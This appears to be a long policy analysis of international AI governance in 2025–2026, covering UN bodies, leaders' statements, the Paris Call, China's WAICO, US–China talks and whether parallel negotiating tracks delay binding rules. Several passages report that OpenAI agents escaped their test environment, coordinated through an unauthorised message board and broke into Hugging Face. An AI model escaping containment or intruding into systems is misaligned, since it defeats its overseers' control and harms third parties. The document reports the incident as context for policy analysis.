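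The consensus ended on 12 February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote in the Assembly on appointing the panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and criticised how officials had chosen its members, AP (2026) reports. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the members came from more than 2,600 candidates whom three UN bodies had reviewed. Russia, China and many American allies voted in favour.

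The panel published its first report days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the panel experts' warning that the facts governments rely on to regulate AI might arrive only after the chance to intervene had passed. This matters for stalling because a government that asks for more evidence before accepting a rule has an ordinary reason to wait, but if the panel is right, that evidence may come only after the harm.

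In September the panel issued a shorter brief on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how agents built by OpenAI had left their test environment in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) recounts the panel's warning that current safeguards were "unravelling". The panel took about two months to produce the brief, so the UN can assemble evidence fairly quickly when an incident is public.

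Stokel-Walker reports that the first Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. A host at the opening described its purpose as "To listen, to learn", according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Participants discussed four groups of themes and could compare positions and form smaller coalitions, but they did not negotiate rules. The next session will take place in New York in 2027.

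The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) also ran an industry-oriented summit in Geneva that week, where it launched a commission on AI. The commission's members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but not the American or Chinese governments. It works on access, trust and digital divides and cannot make rules either. Academics and campaigners complained in an open letter that the commission had no members from civil society.

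The most concrete work of the week was on technical standards. The ITU had already adopted a standard for benchmarking the large models that underlie many AI products, and participants began building a testing system around it. A state-backed Chinese academy leads that effort. Standards are voluntary, but a treaty on testing would need an agreed test, and whoever writes that test will influence which models pass.

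### Why neither body can adopt binding rules

The panel's members are experts who serve as individuals, so they cannot commit a government to anything. The Assembly asked them for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. Governments speak for themselves in the Dialogue, but they cannot vote on rules there. The founding resolution limits both bodies to civilian uses of AI.

The Assembly could change this. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that states could give them "more teeth" at the review in 2027 or 2028. States do not have to wait for that review, because a resolution could open treaty negotiations in a new committee without changing the two bodies.

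Officials in Geneva did not expect binding global frameworks soon. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said they were essentially unachievable in the present political climate and expected national rules with effects abroad instead. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Her assessment is fair for a treaty that every important state would have to join, but too pessimistic about the Assembly's powers, because it can decide by majority.

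### The proposals of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Press reports of 21 or 22 countries seem to count each signature as a country, although Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

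The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They then asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

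Of these texts, the statement comes closest to describing what a treaty body would do. It revives the idea of thresholds from Seoul and specifies what should happen when a model crosses one. But the leaders did not define the thresholds, and the word "explore" does not commit anyone to founding the institution. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, describes the statement as a call for binding oversight, but its wording is weaker than that.

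Its organisers deliberately kept the form vague. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he would personally prefer a UN agency modelled on the IAEA but left the question open because some governments have doubts about the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). He hoped the United States and China would join later. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wanted the G7 and the G20, a group of large economies, to help advance the discussion. The organisers also decided not to ask for a pause in AI development.

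Stubb and Støre had made the statement less precise to gain support, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They left the statement open for others to endorse.

Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Protocols could then add detailed duties, as they did for protecting the ozone layer. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

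Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a halt, given the great powers' rivalry and the money at stake. He wanted states to start where they could cooperate despite their disagreements, with comparable tests, a shared understanding of the risks and quick cross-border reporting of incidents. He named the panel and the Dialogue as possible foundations, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*.

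A framework convention would suit a subject that changes quickly, because its parties could add protocols without renegotiating the whole treaty. One weakness is that states can join it, accept its principles and then refuse every protocol. Much would depend on the voting rule for adopting protocols. In the climate convention, Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters kept the parties from agreeing on one.

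### What followed in October and November

On 9 November 2026 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 participants in Paris and by video, and published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries as signatories (France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Global News also named Japan, whose prime minister took part, as a signatory, but Stanciuc does not list it.

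The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warning of serious incidents and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They would publish non-sensitive results in a public directory. But according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the signatories agreed on no shared limit on risk, and the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the text lacked enforcement power.

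Five of the six countries had also signed the September statement, so 15 of that statement's 20 countries were missing from the Paris list. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Britain's prime minister also took part and promised to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

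The Paris Call improves on September's text in one respect, because developers themselves accepted commitments. But not all of them are new. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral agreed at Bletchley three years earlier to let governments test their models before release.

Russia proposed the autumn's only draft resolution that dealt directly with the new UN bodies. On 24 November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-authored it, and Brazil, India and China voted in favour. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

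The draft supports the work of the panel and the Dialogue and affirms that the UN has a central role in discussing AI. It also calls for wider access to AI and warns against letting a few companies and states monopolise it. Western governments objected mainly to the passages on sharing technology and on development. None of the reported points would create a new institution or open treaty talks. The draft does not cover military uses.

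Vedomosti reports that Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, accused the opponents of trying to postpone important decisions and of hiding behind tricks. The vote is poor evidence of stalling, because the opponents voted openly in a body where they had no veto, and the draft contained no binding rule for them to delay. Chumakov also represents the country that sponsored the draft and won the vote.

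The Assembly opened the cybercrime talks in 2019 by almost the same margin as in this vote, so a majority of this size could start talks on an AI treaty over Western objections. But a treaty made that way might leave out the United States, and Russia did not ask for an AI treaty.

### Preparation or display?

Supporters of the summits and the UN bodies can argue that a treaty needs shared evidence and some trust before anyone drafts it. The scientific reports, the joint tests and the panel's quick brief on the July attack fit this view. Both the September statement and the Paris Call include incident reporting and independent testing, which suggests that at least some governments and developers are converging on the same duties. Supporters can ask for more at Oweke's review.

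The other view is that these texts let governments appear active without accepting any obligation. The thresholds promised in Seoul are the best evidence for this view, because governments set themselves a specific task with a deadline and then dropped it without explanation. The repeated promises on testing also support it. If governments had kept a public record of which models they tested after Bletchley, the companies' promises in 2026 could have built on that record.

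Officials followed the pesticide procedure for years before it became the Rotterdam Convention. The institutes' joint AI tests could develop into a similar procedure, but the summit declarations could not, because most contain no request specific enough to put into practice. None of these AI tracks yet has a date by which states must decide whether to negotiate.

American conduct fits neither view neatly. The United States openly refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement or let the panel's appointment pass, then endorsed the broader New Delhi text. A government that only wanted to look active could have accepted both the statement and the appointment and given up almost nothing. This looks more like open opposition to international oversight than an attempt to hide that opposition. The charge of empty activity applies better to governments that say they want oversight but keep adopting texts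 without a deadline.

Those governments can partly defend the lack of a firm deadline, because one might have driven away the states whose companies build frontier models. But the United States and China did not sign the September statement even without one, so the signatories would lose little by proposing a date among themselves. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues that they need not wait for a treaty. He wants each country to license developers and bar from its market any that fail basic safety requirements. The 20 countries and the EU could do much of this under their own laws, and their willingness to do so would be better evidence of their intentions than another declaration.

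## How do Washington and Beijing choose their forums?

Neither the United States nor China signed the leaders' statement of September 2026, but their policies differ. The United States rejects global rules on AI in principle. China says the United Nations should have the central role, but has also founded its own organisation in Shanghai. Since September the two governments have also been able to use a bilateral dialogue.

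### American policy before and after January 2025

Under President Biden, the United States took part in nearly every forum on AI but mostly supported texts that did not bind it. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it supported a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. But in September it signed a treaty, the Council of Europe's convention, as *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* reports, after winning the right to choose how to deal with private companies.

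The table compares that record with American conduct since President Trump returned to office.

| Forum | Before January 2025 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Signed at Bletchley and Seoul | Refused in Paris, endorsed in New Delhi |
| UN General Assembly | Sponsored one AI resolution and supported China's | Let the panel and the Dialogue pass in August 2025; voted against the panel's members in February 2026 |
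| Council of Europe | Signed the convention | Has not ratified it |
| Talks with China | Meeting in Geneva; written understanding on nuclear weapons | Dialogue and incident channel; unwritten understanding on military AI |
| Companies at home | Voluntary commitments, and an executive order with some reporting duties | Order rescinded; voluntary accord |

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration complained that international bodies had proposed burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of the work on standards. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government opposed every effort to put AI under what he called a "globalist scheme", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

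Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Stan adds that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The United States is objecting to any global authority over AI, whatever its decision rule, so a better-designed UN committee would not resolve the objection.

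The administration does accept some oversight of AI companies if it is voluntary and American. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. No court can enforce it. The previous week's leaders' statement had also called for outsiders to check the companies. But no other government is a party to the accord, so none gains a right to see the auditors' findings.

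### China's organisation in Shanghai

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China supported discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. Two years later, leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian group that includes China and Russia, endorsed the UN's "core role" in decisions on AI, according to GMT8 Press (2025).

By then Premier Li Qiang had also announced the plan for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, including 10 from Africa and 12 from Asia (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The other seven were Belarus, Russia, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela (Supercar Blondie, *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*). Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia,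 signed at the end of July (Qianlong, a Beijing news site), and the total later reached 38. On 6 November, China's legislature approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision with no reservations (reprinted in Beijing Daily).

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Клерк.ру lists its tasks, which include exchanging technology, aligning national strategies and running joint research and teaching projects. Neither account of the agreement gives a voting rule or mentions a power to bind members. A founding government would probably announce a power that important. A summary could more easily leave out the voting rule, which will determine whether China, or any other member, can block a decision.

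In a June 2026 study, Guey and colleagues compared WAICO with fourteen other AI texts and bodies to try to show where it would fit. They gave each text 0, ½ or 1 point for how strongly it stressed each of seven themes. They then calculated a single score by adding the points for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting those for rights and safety. The EU's AI Act scored −2, the Council of Europe convention −1.5, the UN Dialogue 0 and WAICO +2. They also rated how widely each body admitted members. Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combined membership open to every state with a strong leaning towards sovereignty and development. They concluded that a second centre of AI governance was forming and that WAICO would be its first standing organisation.

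WAICO's position looks more unusual partly because of the scale. Three themes add points and only two subtract them, so a text with full marks on all five themes scores +1. UNESCO, which is also open to every state, has a recommendation on AI ethics that scores exactly +1. That is half a point from China's 2023 initiative, the smallest difference the method can record. The study did not test whether independent coders would give the same scores. Four of its five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but the data are public, so others can check the coding.

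A more serious limit is that the study came out before states signed the WAICO agreement, so it scored WAICO from a Chinese statement of intent, while several of the other scores came from treaties and laws that states had already negotiated. But Guey and colleagues also made three predictions, and the early evidence mostly supports them. As predicted, WAICO's members are mainly developing countries, and its reported terms include no test of political values. The third prediction was little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020 by mostly rich democracies, but at least three of that group's members, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, have signed the WAICO agreement.

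### Rival institution or service to developing countries?

Chinese officials say WAICO will serve developing countries. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in November that it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, according to Xinhua. The coding gives this some support, because none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies put development at its centre, while six of the other seven did. Inc. Russia reports that President Xi Jinping has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. That is 1,000 a year, or fewer than ten for each member of the Group of 77, a UN bloc of more than 130 developing countries.

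WAICO also has some features of what Morse and Keohane call competitive regime creation. China never belonged to the G7 or the Global Partnership on AI, so it could not change them from within and had a reason to build an alternative. The concept fits the UN less well, because China obtained its 2024 resolution there by consensus, and developing countries, most of the membership, got a development agenda in the two new AI bodies. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

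The Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily defended the ratification by complaining that AI governance was badly fragmented and that developing countries had too little say in it. The second complaint is a better argument for WAICO than the first, since a new organisation adds to the number of bodies.

Guey and colleagues thought WAICO was best understood as a place where developing countries could agree on a position before taking it to larger forums. This would reconcile China's two policies, because a government that can organise 38 states in Shanghai has more influence in the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote.

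So far, however, WAICO's members have not acted as a bloc. Kenya and South Africa are founding members, but both signed the September statement calling for control of frontier models. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe convention. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the General Assembly in September that technology companies were bypassing the UN and its scientific panel, according to Xinhua. These governments evidently do not think joining WAICO prevents them from supporting other tracks.

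Russia is a founding member of WAICO, but India is not. Клерк.ру reports that Russia also promotes its views in the UN Dialogue, the SCO and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Russia has not asked for an AI treaty, though it did ask for one on cyber operations. India belongs to the SCO, but Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* does not list it among the nine states that issued the group's declaration on AI. India is not avoiding international talks altogether, since it hosted the New Delhi summit and voted for Russia's UN draft in November. Its rivalry with China is a likelier reason for staying out of WAICO than a wish to delay rules. Both Russia and India have resisted a binding text in the CCW.

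### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump has developed direct talks with China further than any other part of Biden's AI diplomacy. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

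Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted by Stan. The two governments will also open a channel for AI incidents, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on in talks before the summit. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

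Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The announced terms don't specify whether Washington would have to contact Beijing, how soon, or whether it would have to name the model. A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, legally binding from the day it was signed, was more specific. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war.

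Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, around the time of the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA, a broadcaster funded by the American government, no written statement after the talks included this understanding. At the summit, Trump also repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

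An unwritten promise can have legal force. The Vienna Convention covers only written treaties, but Article 3 preserves whatever force other agreements have. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an oral assurance its foreign minister had given Denmark about Greenland. But the minister was answering a specific request, and a written record of his reply survived. The Shenzhen understanding is known from one American official's interview, and his description doesn't specify whether a human must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

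Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits defined which decisions must stay with humans. The 2024 Lima understanding was narrower, covering only nuclear weapons, but it was clearer about the decision it reserved for humans, and both governments put it in writing.

### A substitute for wider rules, or a start?

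Some multilateral treaties began with an agreement between two powers. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a negotiating committee in Geneva, and the treaty opened for signature the following year. The United States and China are in a similar position on frontier AI because most of the leading developers are based there. They might also tell each other about a dangerous incident that neither would report to 191 other governments. Both the September statement and Singapore's proposal for a framework convention include incident reporting, so a wider agreement could later use a definition of an incident that the two powers had worked out.

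The dialogue could also become a reason to postpone wider rules. On incidents, Washington accepts a channel with one partner but rejects global rules, which fits the concern about precedent that Busch described in trade disputes. Kratsios went further and ruled out in advance the step from bilateral dialogue to global rules that made the 1967 drafts useful. The announced terms include no mandate to draft an agreement, and the only date they set is for the next exchange, due by November 2026.

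There is little sign so far that the dialogue has displaced other efforts. The United States had rejected global rules before the dialogue began, and other governments have continued with their own proposals. France published the Paris Call six weeks after the dialogue was announced, and Bessent took part in the Paris Call meeting. The incident channel is probably the most realistic starting point for reporting, since both governments have already accepted the idea. It is much less useful for pre-release testing or outside inspection, because the announced terms include neither.

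### Are the two governments stalling?

Since 2025, the United States has mostly refused binding rules openly. Trump has rejected global regulation at the UN General Assembly and at APEC, and his government has asked the G20 to stay out of the subject, so other states have no reason to think that waiting will bring the United States into a treaty. The administration does accept an incident channel with China, which raises the first test for stalling, whether a government's position changes with the forum. But a channel between two governments is a different proposal from an international institution that can verify what companies do, and the administration has explained why it accepts the first and rejects the second.

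The Biden administration was more open to international talks, but most of what it supported was not legally binding. There is little evidence that it was trying to delay a treaty, although non-binding measures could serve that purpose, because no forum was then negotiating binding limits on frontier models and the administration signed the one AI treaty open for signature.

China's conduct is harder to interpret because China has not refused. It supports the UN panel and the Dialogue, neither of which can adopt rules, and WAICO has no reported power to do so either. This policy is consistent with wanting to avoid binding rules, but also with believing that developing countries need access to AI before they need rules for it.

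The second test, whether a government rejects terms it has asked for, gives weak evidence that China is stalling. In 2023 China supported UN discussions about an institution to govern AI. When 20 countries asked UN members in September 2026 to explore creating such an institution, China was not among the first signatories. But a government can stay off another group's statement without opposing its main proposal, and China may object to particular parts, such as outside verification. The third test can't be applied to China because no AI track has proposed a date for starting treaty negotiations. Neither government has published internal documents that would show whether it intends to delay.

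Singapore's proposal could supply better evidence if a state turned it into a resolution to open negotiations in the General Assembly. The United States would probably vote against it and repeat its stated reasons. China would have to decide whether its support for the UN's central role extends to negotiating binding rules there.

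## How far could parallel tracks slow binding rules for frontier AI?

If a state put Singapore's idea to the General Assembly as a resolution to open negotiations, a government that did not want to vote on it could easily propose waiting for any of three other events. The UN's two AI bodies face a review in 2027 or 2028, the next AI summit is in Geneva in 2027, and the CCW's experts on autonomous weapons will report in 2028. None of these is due to produce a binding rule on frontier AI.

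### More than a hundred institutions

Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred AI institutions in 2025 for the first systematic map of them. According to Guey and colleagues, who built on their work, the map shows that the institutions are concentrated in Europe, with no hierarchy and only a weak division of labour. Two bodies may therefore work on the same problem without either having the authority to settle it. A 2023 survey by Global Partners Digital found more than 50 active international initiatives, nearly a quarter of them within the UN system. The two studies counted different things, so they do not show that the number doubled in two years.

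These totals overstate the competition a treaty would face, because few of the bodies could adopt one. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the commitments states have negotiated there as mostly soft law and notes that only a few states take part continuously in the most important frameworks.

### How extra tracks could cause delay

Every additional body needs delegates, and officials at home to instruct them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares AI with environmental law, where hundreds of overlapping agreements produced "treaty congestion". Governments had to send delegates and reports to many bodies, whose secretariats often duplicated each other's work. Cihon and his co-authors already saw signs of this in AI, where meetings around the world took place at the same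 time and several organisations needed the same scarce technical experts.

Extra tracks may weaken a treaty's supporters more than its opponents, because small states and campaign groups have fewer staff than large powers. Natorski's point about participation is consistent with this, although many states may be absent because nobody invited them or because AI is not a priority for them.

A second track also gives governments a reason to wait, as the CCW talks did during the General Assembly's work on autonomous weapons. The European Commission slowed the Council of Europe's talks until it had a mandate. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes "delay and hedging" as one way South Korea, Singapore and India keep their freedom of action among competing approaches to AI, but adds that these states also help bring those approaches together. Singapore proposed its framework convention eight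 months after the paper appeared, so a government that hedges may still want a rule.

The delay is longest when governments wait for one track to finish before starting the next. Three two-year processes take two years if they run side by side, but six if they run one after another.

Rules written in separate bodies can also conflict. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Its parties took nearly three decades to agree on an amendment to phase them down. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) names four international bodies that write technical standards for AI and argues that the overlap lets companies shop among them. If a treaty required developers to test models to "an international standard" without naming one, a company could choose the most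 lenient.

There is one documented case of international AI talks changing forum. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States vetoed the plan at the G7 in 2019, and talks moved to the OECD. In 2020 fifteen founding members, including the United States, launched the Global Partnership on AI. In 2024 Roberts and his co-authors judged that the partnership had made little progress towards agreement on meaningful governance. Nobody had proposed a treaty, so the veto did not delay one, but it did change the kind of body that states created.

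### Illustration: three tracks or one

Suppose one track has a 20 per cent chance of producing a binding rule, and governments open two more with the same chance. If the tracks succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, so the chance of at least one success rises to 49 per cent.

If the three tracks have to share the staff and attention that one had before, and the chance for each falls to 6 per cent, their combined chance is 17 per cent, slightly lower than for a single track.

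| Situation | Chance for each track | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| One track | 20% | 20% |
| Three independent tracks, each with full effort | 20% | 49% |
| Three independent tracks with divided effort | 6% | 17% |
| Three independent tracks at the break-even point | about 7.2% | 20% |
| Three tracks that one holdout can stop together | 20% | 24.8% |

To break even, each of the three tracks needs a little more than a third of the original 20 per cent chance of success. If a track's chance were proportional to the effort put into it, each would have a 6.7 per cent chance, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be just under 19 per cent. Splitting the effort improves the overall chance only if the last few delegates in a single forum were adding little, which is plausible in a negotiation where everyone is waiting for one government.

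If one government can stop every track, the tracks are not independent. Suppose this holdout has a 25 per cent chance of accepting a rule, and each track then has an 80 per cent chance of completing one. A single track has a 20 per cent chance overall. Three tracks raise this to 24.8 per cent, and no number of tracks can raise it above 25. If dividing effort among three tracks cuts each one's 80 per cent chance to 40, the overall chance is 19.6 per cent. Adding tracks therefore raises the overall chance by less than five points, whereas doubling the chance that the holdout accepts would raise it from 20 to 40 per cent with a single track.

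The percentages are invented, and in practice negotiators on different tracks rarely seek the same rule. But the example shows that the most important factor is whether the same government can block every track.

### One strong body or many linked ones?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of trade and environmental bodies to ask whether a single organisation should govern AI. They found that a central body can save its members money, coordinate policy and, if states design it well, deter forum shopping. The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with its rules.

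But a single forum can also be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to agree to cut them by 38 per cent. Negotiators spent some of the extra time on new subjects such as patents, so the number of members does not explain all the difference.

Cihon and colleagues add that talks on a new technology tend to move slowly when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, and both would slow a central forum as well as several small ones. A central body that failed publicly could discredit later attempts, and one that survived without achieving anything could block better attempts. They consider being locked into a badly designed institution worse than fragmentation.

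They leave open whether forum shopping helps or harms. It could delay or weaken urgent rules on AI, but the landmine campaign used it to escape a deadlock. In 2020 they advised watching whether the separate bodies contradicted one another, worked together or filled gaps. By late 2026 several proposals overlapped on incident reporting and testing, but no body had filled the gap on binding limits.

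Roberts and colleagues prefer to strengthen existing institutions. They argue that two separate problems, distrust between rival states and dysfunction in international bodies, make it harder to create new ones. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would also need unprecedented access to private companies. Even the IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantial powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

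Roberts and his co-authors see the main advantage of having several forums as the ability to continue work in one while politics blocks another. They cite climate policy, where governments gave up on a single central bargain after the 2009 Copenhagen summit and encouraged action by cities, companies and individual states. They accept that AI involves more rivalry between states than climate does, and that participants in a loose system can avoid responsibility or break their promises.

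The case Roberts and his co-authors make is stronger for AI policy as a whole, which they treat as a set of loosely connected problems, than for a rule on frontier models. A housing authority can follow good rules on automated decisions whatever other countries do, but a developer that escapes pre-release testing in one country can offer its model in others. They also suggest that agreement among China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. If so, the number of forums matters less than whether those three agree.

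Several policy institutes also defend a dispersed system. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that no single government or body can keep up with such a fast-moving technology and favours a "network of networks". Its later piece, *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, gives the reporting framework for the G7's code, which can connect to transparency duties under the EU's AI Act, as an example of how separate rules can fit together. CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* treats incompatible national rules as a fact that companies must learn to handle. These arguments deal mostly with how companies and regulators can live with many sets of rules, and less with how to obtain a treaty that the leading powers do not want.

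Research on other subjects also reaches no general conclusion. *The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025) argues that overlapping institutions can help or harm cooperation, depending on why governments turn an overlap into an open conflict. The arms cases fit this argument. Norway opened a rival track on cluster munitions to get a stronger rule, and the United States then supported the original track to get a weaker one.

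### The view that interests are the obstacle

Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that governments' interests in international AI rules conflict, so no institutional design will satisfy them all. He thinks many advocates mistakenly treat these rules as a coordination problem, in which governments want compatible things and need only the right institution to achieve them.

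Leicht argues that the United States needs little from other governments. It hosts most frontier developers and controls much of the chip supply, so if it wanted to change how companies build or release AI, it could usually do so through its own law. Verification would also require large concessions from both the United States and China. Inspectors might need access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, or to details of its training, and each government increasingly guards these as strategic secrets. Leicht also argues that middle-ranking states have little leverage or expertise, and that the United States and China may suspect them of using regulation to catch up.

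His other main argument is that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is and how much it matters, and each change can lead them to reopen a bargain. The EU's AI Act began as technical regulation of a consumer market. When AI became a matter of economic strategy, heads of government re-examined compromises that officials had already reached, and the law nearly failed.

Leicht therefore expects narrow agreements made in haste after a shock, when interests briefly align. He compares them with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, signed once Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. He also compares them with the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which had American, Chinese and Russian support but did not last.

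Events in 2026 fit much of this. The United States rejected global rules in principle, whatever the forum. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the United States agreed with China on a narrow channel for AI incidents, although it is unclear how much the attack prompted the agreement. Leicht's account of middle-ranking states has held up less well, because the leaders of 20 countries, most of them in that group, signed the September call for control of frontier models. However, Leicht says these states lack leverage, and they have not yet shown otherwise.

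Parallel tracks matter less if he is right about interests, but more if he is right about timing. If governments are willing to agree only briefly, it matters whether a forum already has a mandate when they are. The test ban's negotiators had a mandate while the nuclear powers were willing, and they finished within three years. The mandate for a ban on fissile material had produced no treaty by 2006, when the United States rejected the verification it had once accepted.

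How much parallel tracks could slow a binding rule therefore depends on the treaty. American refusal is now the main obstacle to a treaty that includes both the United States and China, and closing every other track would probably not change that. Parallel tracks could more easily delay a treaty among willing states. The September signatories say they want oversight, but their officials have several meetings to attend and several reviews they could wait for. This could plausibly delay a treaty by a year or two, though no AI treaty has yet been delayed by a known amount of time in this way.

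### What two years of delay may cost

A year or two is short in treaty-making, but frontier models change a great deal in that time. METR, an American research group, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. Its main figure, the 50 per cent time horizon, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months for the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time.

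The CCW's new mandate on autonomous weapons shows how long one round of diplomacy can take. It lasts two years, though it does not cover frontier models. If the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. At seven months per doubling, it grows about 11-fold.

Such growth could make a rule out of date while states are still writing it. Suppose the best model can handle 16-hour tasks when talks begin, and the draft requires outside inspection once a model can handle 100-hour tasks. Models would pass that threshold after about 11 months if task length doubles every four months, or after about 18 or 19 months if it doubles every seven. Either way, they would pass it before a two-year negotiation ended. Negotiators could avoid this by letting a technical body adjust the threshold, but they would then have to agree on how that body decides.

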